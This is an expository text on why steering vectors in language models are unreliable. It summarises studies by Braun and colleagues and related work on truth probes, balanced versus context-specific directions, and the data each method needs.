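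Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. They compared seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, each with 250 training and 500 test questions.

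Averaged over the datasets, every prompt type raised the margin for the target answer, but the margin fell on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt type. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. If the effects had followed a bell curve, a share of 29% to 43% would mean that their standard deviation was about two to six times their mean. These percentages include any fall in the margin, however small, so they do not measure how often steering changed the model's answer.

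### Signs that a steering vector will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training activations helped predict which datasets would steer well. The first is directional agreement, the cosine between each individual difference dᵢ and the steering vector. The second is the separability of the two kinds of answer along the steering direction, measured by d′. Datasets with higher values had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the answer the wrong way.

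*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in 2026, develops these results further and concludes that a single linear direction is too restrictive for some behaviours. This explanation fits the measurements, but both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions, and they predicted the reliability of whole datasets, not of individual questions.

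The two measures can also disagree. In the example with tG = (1, 0) and tP = (0, 2), half of the differences point along (1, 2) and half along (1, −2). Their mean points along (1, 0) and has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each difference, yet true and false statements separate perfectly along it. Low agreement with high separability therefore suggests that the average has removed a large but irrelevant part of the differences. If both are low, the cases probably share no useful direction.

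### Balanced directions and directions for each context

One remedy is to let the direction depend on the context. For truth, this means using tG + tP for affirmative statements and tG − tP for negated ones. In the same example, with all directions rescaled to length 1, true and false statements are 2√5 (about 4.5) apart along these directions, compared with 2 along the balanced one. With equal noise in every direction, the larger separation would mean fewer errors. But if the researcher mistakes a negated statement for an affirmative one, the answer reverses.

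Building a separate steering vector for each subgroup also takes more data. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from random samples of 5 to 30 questions varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Dividing 250 questions into eight subgroups would leave only about 31 for each vector. Reporting results by subgroup is easier because it needs no new vectors, but the researcher still has to know which subgroups matter.

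Researchers who want a general direction have a good reason to keep the balanced average, because it cancels out what they want to exclude. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth probe built from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements had an AUC of 1.0 within each group. On new statements in 15 models, its median AUC was 0.96.

AUC is itself a summary over all possible thresholds, but a practical detector has to use a single threshold. With a threshold at which the probe labelled only 1% of false statements as true, the median share of true statements it labelled correctly was 50%.

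Balancing also removes only the differences the researcher balanced. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. With both added, the truth direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the original in the early and middle layers. Adding only the question changed the direction little. The direction also depended on the type of task. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities were in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model did represent some of the relevant information, but in a different direction.
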